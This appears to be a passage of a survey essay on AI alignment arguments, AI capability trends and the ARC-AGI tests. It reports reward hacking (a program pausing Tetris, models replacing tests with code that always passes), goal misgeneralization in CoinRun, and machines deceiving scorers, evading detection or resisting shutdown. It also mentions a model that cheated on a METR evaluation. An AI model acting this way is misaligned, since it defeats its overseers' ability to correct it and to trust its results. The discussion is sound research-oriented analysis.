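Asking is worth 5 to the machine. It would be worth nothing if the machine were certain of the 30, and it is worth less if the owner often judges wrongly. Russell's proposal therefore depends on the machine staying uncertain for as long as it could be mistaken. It also needs a way to infer what people want from their often careless behaviour. Nobody has yet built a general system this way.

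### Four premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky has put the case in its most pessimistic form. His essay *AGI Ruin*, which first appeared in 2022, is on the website of MIRI, the AI safety institute he helped to found. He, Wiener, Bostrom and Russell stress different parts of an argument with four premises:

1. A machine's ability and its goals can vary separately.
2. What people want is hard to write down or to score.
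3. Training settles a machine's behaviour only for the kinds of cases it covers.
4. The world corrects a machine's false beliefs, but not its wrong goals.

Therefore developers can make a machine more and more capable without making its goals right, and the goals need separate work.

Bostrom and Armstrong defend the first premise. The second premise covers more than the difficulty of defining happiness, because developers who cannot write a goal down can instead ask people to score the results. Yudkowsky argues that people make regular, predictable mistakes when scoring, so a machine that learned to please them perfectly would learn to exploit those mistakes. He adds that a machine can also get a high score by deceiving the scorers or taking over the scoring.

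Machines have found simpler loopholes for years. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, describes a program that paused a game of Tetris forever so that it could not lose. He also mentions the risk that a system rewarded for passing software tests will replace them with a line of code that always reports success. Both are examples of reward hacking, and in these cases a programmer can usually see afterwards how to fix the reward.

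### A game in which the reward was right

Failures can occur even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The agent, a neural network that saw only the pixels on the screen, received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not just memorize them, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

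After the agent learned to play well, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the monsters and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, going to the coin and going to the right had always earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favor learning one over the other.

They called this goal misgeneralization. In reward hacking, a machine scores well in a way its designers did not want, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly on exactly the reward its designers wanted. So even a perfect formula for human happiness would not be enough to solve Bostrom's problem.

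To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply to the right, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, had learned a different wrong goal from the part that chooses actions. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to its estimates.

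An agent that walks into a pit has not misgeneralized its goal, only played badly. To separate the two failures, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

R is a possible goal, η(R) is how likely that goal seemed beforehand, and p(τ | R) is the probability that something pursuing R would take the path τ. Adding up η(R) p(τ | R) over the possible goals gives the probability of τ if the agent is pursuing a goal. The alternative, p_dev(τ), is the same kind of sum over fixed sets of reactions with no goal behind them. If the agent earns little reward and the first probability is larger on average, the agent has misgeneralized its goal.

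In a small grid world, one program walked efficiently to the place where the target used to be. Its path was about eight million times more likely if it had a goal than if it did not. Another program had memorized a single route and got lost when it started somewhere else. The same calculation gave it only a 7 percent chance of having a goal. Langosco and colleagues concede that nobody can do this calculation for a large system, and that it is hard to decide how likely each goal was to begin with.

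The fault in CoinRun was easy to reduce. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could then find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels, without any information about rewards, and would turn back for a coin it had passed. The ordinary agent in the same experiment got the coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline agent, which got it 55.50 percent of the time. Even that advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

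The easiest of these remedies works only if somebody has noticed that the coin's position is misleading, and nobody can list every such coincidence in the training data of a general system. Sometimes there is also no right answer until the designers supply one. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The target in training had always been both yellow and a line, so the agent could not learn from the reward alone whether its designers cared about colour or shape.

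These experiments show that a skilled agent can learn the wrong goal from the right reward. But they used small networks and were designed to produce this failure, so they are poor evidence of how often it would happen in a system trained on much of what people have written about what they want.

Yudkowsky worries about cases that training can never include. Nobody can let a dangerous machine try to kill its operators, mark the attempt as wrong and train it again. Developers have to train it where it is harmless and hope its good behaviour carries over to situations where it could do harm. In CoinRun, the remedy was to train on levels with randomly placed coins, but developers have no equivalent for the most serious cases.

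### What corrects a wrong goal

Yudkowsky argues that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". Any capable machine has to generalize to new situations, but he thinks its goals won't generalize along with its skills, because only the skills get corrected. A delivery robot that wrongly believes a bridge is open will drive to it, find it closed and update its map. Another robot might aim to have parcels scanned as delivered, whether or not they arrive. As long as scanning and delivery go together, nothing it encounters on the road will correct that goal.

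Better learning can even make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that uses one model to predict the results of its actions and another to judge how good those results are. Better predictions will probably prevent some blunders. But if the model that judges results is biased, better predictions will also make the agent plan more competently towards the wrong result.

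Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution, which he regards as the only case in which an outside optimization process has produced general intelligence. Natural selection "trained" people only to leave descendants, but they acquired tastes for food, sex and company instead. Those tastes led to children well enough until people invented contraception. Human intelligence carried over to new tasks such as landing on the Moon, but the pursuit of reproduction did not carry over to modern life.

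A single case is weak evidence for a law, and developers have options that evolution lacked. Byrnes points out that evolution shaped people's inborn drives, which then shaped what each person came to want. A programmer can write the drives directly, so the result can go wrong at one step instead of two. He thinks this is probably better, though still a serious problem.

Byrnes also narrows the claim about correction. A machine that keeps learning gets a reward after each new action, so a mistaken estimate of what is good does not last long. He sees two exceptions. The machine may do something irreversible, such as editing its own reward or building a new AI. It may also deliberately avoid the experience that would change it, just as people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted.

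The fourth premise is therefore too strong. A reward is part of the world, and people can use it to correct a machine's goals, as companies do when customers complain. The premise is defensible if it says only that correction has to come from people, who must notice the fault while they can still correct it. This is Wiener's condition again. Yudkowsky thinks developers will fail to meet it, because the first serious mistake with a sufficiently powerful system would kill everyone, so they could not try again.

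A machine that let people correct it would avoid much of this danger. Researchers call this property corrigibility. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI looked for a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown itself, and did not find one. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running. For example, a machine with the goal of fetching coffee can't do so if it has been switched off. He compares training such a machine to be corrigible to training a calculator to get all of arithmetic right except for answering 555 to 222 + 222. Byrnes is more hopeful. People care about how they act as well as about results, and someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend does not look for loopholes in friendship. He sees no reason why a machine could not care about both too.

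Yudkowsky also asserts that ability has a relatively simple core, which learning tends to find, and that alignment has no such core. He gives much less support for the claim about alignment than for the claim about ability. One small institute's failure to find a simple formula for alignment is not strong evidence that none exists. He thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, so he doesn't claim that alignment is impossible.

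### Known methods or an undiscovered core

People who think goals are the hard part disagree about how much is left to discover about making AI capable. Paul Christiano, who later helped to develop training on human preferences, wrote in the 2016 essay *Prosaic AI alignment* that developers might build general AI by scaling up and combining techniques much like those they already had, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He thought this was plausible enough to prepare for, though he did not claim it would happen.

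If general AI were built without a theory of intelligence, Christiano argued, nobody would know how to align it, and building it would not necessarily teach them how. Safety researchers therefore could not wait for such a theory, which might never come, and they already had systems of roughly the right kind to work on. Someone who agrees with Christiano can accept Amodei's whole account of ability and still think that the main task, alignment, has hardly begun.

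In *Human Compatible*, Russell says that general AI still needs several conceptual breakthroughs, including a real understanding of language and ways of building up knowledge over time. But he doesn't see this as a reason to put off work on goals, because nobody can predict when the breakthroughs will come.

Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute thinks a single discovery matters most. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He describes it as roughly one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units, with a design that has to fit in the genome. Humans went from the African savannah to farming, computers and rockets with that same design, unmodified. There are dozens of theories of how the units work, but none has produced a simulation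 that does anything like what a cortex does.

He answers the objection that somebody would have found such an algorithm by now. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and the proof may still turn out to be short. Nobody put wheels on suitcases for a long time either, though the idea is simple.

A better way to learn probably exists, but Byrnes' further claims are much more speculative. He guesses that somebody could train a system of human ability on one gaming graphics chip, an estimate he says he has not defended in this essay. He also thinks that getting from the first impressive results to a system far beyond human ability would take between 0 and 30 person-years of work. He guesses that general AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, a range no narrower than most.

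*Foom & Doom 2* explains why he expects this discovery to be dangerous. Pre-training turns observation directly into behaviour, because a language model learns to write what people write, and their ordinary decency comes along with their skills. Byrnes illustrates how much this contributes with the partly invented chances that a model will produce a difficult proof:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
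|---|---|
| Before any training | 10^−50 |
| After pre-training | 0.1 percent |
| After training on preferences | 1 percent |
| After RL on verifiable tasks | 30 percent |

Pre-training covers 47 of the 49.5 powers of ten between the first figure and the last, or about 95 percent.

Byrnes thinks people learn from one another in a different way. If you see Ahmed queuing for ice cream, you learn where to get ice cream and how long it takes, but you will join the queue only if you already want some. In the same way, a machine with brain-like learning could watch people being kind all day and learn only facts about kindness. Its goals would come from its reward function, the code that calculates its reward. Byrnes says that "nobody knows what to put in that slot" to stop the machine from trying to kill everyone.

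A programmer can only punish the bad behaviour she detects, so a machine that avoids getting caught earns the same reward as one that avoids doing harm. Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable machine to learn to avoid getting caught. He also doesn't think that a reward from a network trained on human judgements would work. Developers use such networks on language models, but only to make small changes to behaviour learned in pre-training. If they train a model harder against the network, it finds nonsense that the network scores highly. A brain-like system would need this harder training from the start, because it has no other source of ability, and it would be clever enough for its exploits to be dangerous.

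Byrnes believes there is a solution, because most people care about others, and their genes must somehow bring this about. He guesses that the human reward for compassion and following norms would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code. He thinks it must respond to a person's thoughts as well as their actions. Finding those lines is part of his research. He hopes that people looking for the core of intelligence keep failing until somebody has a much better plan.

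Good behaviour by current models hardly counts against Byrnes's argument, which makes the argument awkward to test. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, Liron returned to him after noticing that Anthropic's programming agent had become very capable but remained friendly and open to correction. Byrnes can attribute this to imitation, which his future machine would not have. But he does make one prediction about language models, that more RL for success at tasks will tend to make them more deceptive unless developers find a way to prevent it.

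In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed the sharp division between the two kinds of system. He expects many safety methods to work on both, including training on human feedback and tools for examining what happens inside a network. He also thinks developers would probably build a language model into any new kind of learner. If so, the new system would start with some human habits, and work on current models would be more useful than Byrnes believes.

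### Objections, and the premises they deny

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that a machine brilliant enough to take over the world would not be idiotic enough to ruin it through an elementary misunderstanding. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argues that weighing conflicting goals against one another is part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to put it in. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly doubts that anyone can separate intelligence from common sense, emotion and values and then attach an arbitrary goal to it. Both deny the first premise, at least for anything that deserves to be called intelligent. (Pinker accepts a version of it elsewhere, when he says that being clever does not make a machine want power.)

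Pinker and Mitchell have a strong case against the bottle factory. A machine that could not tell that its owner wanted to sell the bottles would lack something most people count as intelligence. But understanding what people want is different from wanting it too. A good con artist understands his victims' wishes very well, and Byrnes cites intelligent people without compassion as proof that a person can understand what others want without sharing their wishes. Pinker and Mitchell therefore give a reason to expect fewer misunderstandings, but not goodwill.

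Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, denies the second premise, that people's wishes are hard to write down or score. GPT-4 usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and it could tell right from wrong fairly reliably. Barnett took this as evidence that specifying human values is easier than MIRI had suggested. This is a fair point against Bostrom's picture of a programmer defining happiness one word at a time, because a model can now learn the meaning from text. Byrnes would reply that a model that judges ordinary cases well may still be a bad target for a powerful optimizer, because the optimizer will search for the unusual cases that the model judges wrongly.

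Others say that perfect alignment is the wrong aim. People disagree with one another and change their minds, so there is no single set of values to load, and societies get by with laws and institutions that restrain imperfect people. If so, nobody needs to write down everything people want, which contradicts the second premise. Yudkowsky answers that he has never asked for perfection. He would accept a powerful machine with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks present methods cannot achieve even that. Byrnes agrees that there is no exact scale for how good the future is. He thinks the target may be fairly wide, because a machine could be acceptable if it reliably left the large decisions to people. The remaining dispute is about how hard it is to meet a minimum standard.

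Jeff Hawkins, who studies the brain to build AI, says in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that a machine has no motives unless its designers put them in. LeCun's 2022 paper proposes giving a machine a fixed, hand-written measure of cost and having it choose the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Both think designers can simply choose a machine's goals. They therefore deny that the goals are hard to specify, and they deny or overlook the third premise, that training may instil a different goal from the one intended.

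A machine with no motives would be safe but not much use, because it would have no reason to finish anything. Once it has a goal, it also has reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, though no designer chose these aims. LeCun's design has an advantage over the CoinRun agent because its basic costs stay fixed during training, but somebody still has to write those costs correctly. His design also includes a trainable critic, which estimates future costs when the machine cannot plan far enough ahead to calculate them. This critic could learn the wrong thing, as the critic in CoinRun did when it learned to value the wall.

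## How much progress came from scale and how much from new ideas

Supporters of the resources view point to years of steadily rising test scores. But a model can score higher because its developer bought more chips or because somebody found a better way to use them, and only the first kind of gain shows what more chips alone would do.

### How far the trend has held

No single test can track progress for long, because leading tests often saturate within two years of release, as Sarma and colleagues note. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, therefore combines more than fifty tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on how far the model's ability C exceeds the test's difficulty D:

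score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* sets how sharply the score rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If *a* were 0.1, a value invented for this example, a model whose ability was 14 points above the difficulty would score 80 percent. Epoch chooses the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the results together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

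On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 126, o1 (December 2024) 143 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) 162. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for that model, which OpenAI released in September. The newest score is 174, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI trends. Epoch refits the whole index when it adds models and tests, so a model's score can change by a few points between editions. GPT-4, for example, has 122 in the November edition.

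The two fixed points avoid most of this problem. The best score rose from 130 to 150 in 413 days, or about 18 points a year, and then from 150 to 174 in about fifteen months, or about 19 points a year. On this rough measure the trend has held, but the second figure depends heavily on one release. It would be only 15 points a year if the measurement stopped at GPT-6 Astra.

Progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's fitted line for reasoning models, which write out long steps before they answer, rises 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of them. The line for other models rises 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when growth became about 90 percent faster, and reports a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Reasoning models appeared between those two dates, so they are a plausible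 cause, though the April date is slightly too early.

METR's time horizon measures the length of task that an AI agent can complete. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks, has the agents attempt them, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it needs a higher success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR also uses the same curve to find an 80 percent horizon. If k is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of h.

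The best horizon rose from about two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026. Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days. At that rate, the horizon would have passed 50 hours by November, but nobody can confirm this because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. METR also did not consider its June figures robust for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated in the test.

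Neither measure shows that models are equally good at everything, or that they can do a job. GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

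### Counting better methods as computing power

To estimate algorithmic progress, researchers measure how much less computing power a later method needs to reach the same score. If a method from 2023 needs 9 × 10^24 calculations to reach some score and a method from 2025 needs 10^24, then two years of better methods had the same effect as a ninefold increase in computing power, or threefold a year.

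Companies rarely train old and new methods side by side at full size, so researchers have to infer the difference from models that vary in many ways at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), with more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. In simplified form, they took a scaling law like the one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted and let each year's better methods make the model and its data count as larger:

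L = E + A/(N·u^t)^a + B/(D·v^t)^b

Here t is the number of years since the start, and u and v are the yearly gains. As before, L is the loss, N the number of weights and D now the amount of data. They found that the computing power needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which is a gain of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times a year

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimated how quickly better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. The margin of error for the halving time was five to fourteen months, which means efficiency grew by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. The paper also found that growth in computing power contributed more to the improvement in language models than better methods did.

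Later estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues used the capabilities index to estimate a factor of about 6 per year, with a range from 1 to 50. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI estimated a factor of 16 to 60 per year, though he presented this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

The choice of estimate decides which side seems to have the better case. Globaia puts the growth in training computing power at about five times a year. Gains from computing power and from methods multiply, so the share due to methods is the logarithm of the yearly gain from methods divided by the logarithm of the combined gain:

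| Source of estimate | Yearly gain from methods | Combined yearly gain | Share due to methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 | 15 | 41 percent |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, central | 6 | 30 | 53 percent |
| The same, low end | 1 | 5 | 0 percent |
| The same, high end | 50 | 250 | 71 percent |
| Scher, low end | 16 | 80 | 63 percent |
| Scher, high end | 60 | 300 | 72 percent |

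The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked at how well models predict text, and their data end in 2023, so they leave out most of what developers have since gained from RL. Test scores include those gains, but working out how much of a score comes from scale requires a set of models that share a method and differ only in computing power. Few companies publish such sets, which is one reason the range is as wide as 1 to 50.

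Scher measured how fast other developers catch up with the best models. For each level of ability, he looked for the model that had reached it with the least training so far. Followers have an advantage on this measure because they can train a small model on a large model's answers, and the figure for the small model's training normally leaves out the training of the large one. His rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast the best models improve, and its rows in the table probably overstate how much new methods contribute at the frontier.

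None of the three calculations includes the computing power a model uses when it answers. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens where an older model wrote fifty. If that raises its score, the whole gain counts as better methods, although part of it comes from using more computing power on each question.

### Gains that appear only in large models

Dividing progress into shares also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computing power in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work implied that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to identify which inventions were responsible.

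They began with ablations, removing one improvement at a time and retraining the model. In small models, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. They estimated from other published work that the untested improvements added less than another factor of 10. Multiplied together, these come to less than 100, which left a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

They found most of it by comparing recurrent networks, the older design for language, with transformers at several sizes. The transformer's error fell faster as computing power increased, so its advantage grew with scale. Suppose, with invented exponents, that the avoidable part of the error falls as C^−0.05 for a recurrent network and as C^−0.06 for a transformer, and that the two are equal at some small amount of computing power C_0. To match a transformer trained with C, the recurrent network needs more computing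 power by a factor of

(C/C_0)^(0.06/0.05 − 1) = (C/C_0)^0.2

The transformer saves a factor of 10 at a hundred thousand times C_0 and a factor of 100 at ten billion times C_0, even though its design is unchanged.

With such scale-dependent gains included, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 6,930, most of which came from the change to transformers. The better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found also produced a gain that grew with scale. The factor of 6,930 is based on extrapolation, because nobody has trained a recurrent network at the size of today's largest models. If it is roughly right, methods for small models have improved far more slowly than a factor of 3 a year. It would also mean that there is no single answer to how much of the progress came from scale, because the transformer would have been a modest improvement without large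 computers, and they would have achieved much less without it.

### The transformer

The transformer comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, most of them at Google. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and has to keep everything it has read in a list of numbers of fixed length. A transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. It computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query q, a key k and a value v. The attention that token i pays to token j is

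w_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m/√d)

where d is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all the tokens the model can see. The model then averages the values v, using these weights. If a pronoun's query matches two earlier nouns with scores of 2 and 0 after division by √d, the first noun gets 88 percent of the attention and the second 12 percent. During training the model can do this for all the tokens at once, which suits chips that perform many calculations in parallel.

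Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had already added attention to a recurrent network for translation in 2014. Vaswani and colleagues showed that the rest of the recurrent network was unnecessary, and they kept gradient descent and the usual objective. The transformer changes only the network's layout, so it is a refinement by the list of known methods given earlier for testing Amodei's claim. Under the other test proposed there, a new method is a discovery if the old one falls well short even with a hundred times more training. The transformer passes that test only once models are large enough, so anyone who ran it on small models to save compute would have wrongly classed the transformer as a refinement.

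It took very little computing power to find. Sutskever told Patel that no experiment in the paper used more than 64 GPUs. The largest model trained on eight of them for three and a half days:

8 × 3.5 × 24 = 672 GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues used about 600 times as many GPU-hours for their study of RL, on much faster chips.

Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer to improve translation. They planned to try it on images, sound and video next, but did not forecast that it would become the basis of general language models, and there is no well-known forecast of this by anyone else. The first detailed scaling laws for transformers followed in 2020. People who relied on scaling recurrent networks in 2016 would have been right that larger models would improve, but they could not have foreseen the invention that made scaling so effective.

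### Reasoning models

Almost every part of a reasoning model existed before OpenAI released o1. Ronald Williams published the basic RL rule in 1992. For a language model it is roughly

θ_new = θ_old + η(R − b)∇log p(y)

Here y is the answer the model wrote, p(y) is the probability it gave to that answer, R is the reward and b is the average reward on similar attempts. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem in 30 percent of its attempts and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, so b is 0.3. A correct answer then has R − b = 0.7, and training makes it more likely. A wrong one has −0.3 and becomes less likely. Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that large models solve more problems if a prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps.

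The new finding in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) was that applying RL to a pre-trained model works without much else, provided the model is good enough to start with. The researchers used a reward that depended mainly on the final answer, and the model's score on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. They also tried grading each step and searching through a tree of possible steps, as game-playing programs do, but got neither to work well.

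This goes beyond Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis, but it fits Amodei's 2017 list, which already included RL as an option. Sutskever finds it hard to draw the line between a new idea and a refinement. He told Patel that if somebody finds a completely different way to train models, it becomes "a little bit ambiguous" whether that is scaling or a better use of the same resources.

DeepSeek reported that the RL stage took about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5 percent of the 2.8 million needed to train the underlying model. OpenAI has not published the figure for o1. In January 2025 Jiayi Pan, a student at Berkeley, reproduced the effect on a number puzzle for about $30. A model with half a billion weights only learned to guess, while models with 1.5 billion or more learned to try possibilities and check them. A researcher who tried the same idea on a weaker model could easily have concluded that the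 idea was bad.

Some researchers predicted this step, unlike the transformer. Andy Jones found in 2021, using programs that play the board game Hex, that developers could trade training for thinking time at a regular rate. Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that plan ahead, joined OpenAI in July 2023 and wrote that a general version of such methods could be worth having even if it made answers a thousand times as expensive. He did not publish a method, but he knew what kind to look for fourteen months before OpenAI released o1.

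Sutskever divides recent AI history into an age of research, from roughly 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from roughly 2020 to 2025. He says companies liked scaling because more data and computing power would reliably bring better results, which made it a low-risk investment. The transformer fits his first period, but reasoning models appeared near the end of his second. Either research continued during the age of scaling, or reasoning models were a form of scaling.

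### A faster pace at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes most of it, as of October 2026, to AI models that help with the research.

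Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that methods must have improved much more than twice as fast. In the table's central case, computing power grows 5 times a year and methods add a factor of 6, which makes 30. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of such progress into one:

30² = 900 times a year

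If computing power still grows only fivefold, the remaining factor of 180 must come from better methods. On a logarithmic scale, this is 2.9 times the old rate, within Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

A factor of 180 in one year is hard to believe, and the doubling itself is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz) adds that the public models alone would fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, though the unreleased models make this hard to maintain.

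Outsiders cannot learn what the better methods are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing what drives the speedup might give others "a roadmap". This is some evidence that the speedup comes from knowledge and not just chips, since reading about a data centre would not enable a competitor to copy it. It does not show whether Anthropic has found one important idea or hundreds of small improvements.

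### Using the past to judge the next step

The two inventions give the resources view some support. Both kept neural networks and gradient descent and combined parts that were already public, and neither discovery required the largest computers of its day. If the remaining obstacles to a capable system are like the ones these inventions overcame, the people already working on them may well succeed.

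People who think a piece is missing can cite the same cases, because laboratories that had only enlarged the models of 2016 would have fallen far behind. Epoch's slower line, 6 points a year, is a poor guide to how fast models would have improved without reasoning training. Its last record-holder is GPT-4.5, from February 2025, and by then companies were putting much of their effort into reasoning models. Nobody knows how far training on prediction alone would have gone with that effort.

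The yearly rates do not predict when the next invention will come. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of the decade's gain came from one change, the transformer, so progress was less steady than a rate of 3 times a year suggests. The two inventions came seven years apart, and two cases are too few to estimate when a third will come. The next one may also look unpromising in small experiments, as Javed expects of his own approach, so a company that tests ideas on small models first could discard it.

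These calculations are also limited because Epoch's index measures only how well a finished model does on a set of tests. It does not measure how much practice the model needed or whether the model would be better at the same work six months later. The index would be about the same with or without a method that improved only continual learning, so the trend could continue for years without settling whether Sutskever and Patel are right about what is missing.

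## Whether current systems learn and generalize as people do

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns something new, an ability Epoch's index does not measure. The best models scored close to zero on each of the last two versions when it was released. Models built with the known methods now match or beat ordinary people on many of the puzzles, so the dispute is now over whether these models learn better than their predecessors or have only practised on more kinds of puzzle.

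### Three versions of ARC-AGI

In ARC-AGI-1, a test from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the input grids show green lines on a black background, and in the output grids every area enclosed by green has turned yellow. The solver has to notice that an area stays black if its outline has a gap. The puzzles need only simple ideas, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so education should give little advantage.

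ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles often combine several rules or have a rule that changes with the context. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tested the puzzles on members of the public, at least two people solved each one within two attempts. The average person solved about 60 percent. The best verified score for a model rose from 3.0 percent in May 2025 to 92.5 percent in July 2026.

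ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games in March 2026. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, the agent is "never told the objective nor provided instructions". One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and patrols. A player has to discover by trial and error that the walls block the way, that the patrols move, and that there is something to reach.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

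score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model scores 25 percent. The human figure at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players. At least one person solved each game.

The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent in the foundation's revised figures. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under one set of conditions and 99.9 percent under another.

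### Why one model has two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features for managing context. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it becomes too long for the available space.

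The gap between the two harnesses has persisted in newer models, as the scores that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports from December show:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 percent | 99.9 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 percent | 100 percent |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 percent | 97.5 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 percent | no score given |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with its reasoning turned off, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. Because there was no reasoning to preserve, most of that advantage probably came from a fuller record of the game.

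The higher score is still legitimate, because the adapter contains no information about the games and human players also keep their memory between moves. Chollet applies the same standard in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he rules out harnesses that people made for the test or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. The launch tests show why the difference matters. With a harness that people had written by hand for one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on that game and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

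The foundation still thinks a future general AI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness. It calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalization, but says it is not claiming Astra is general AI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. Its bar for general AI is the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

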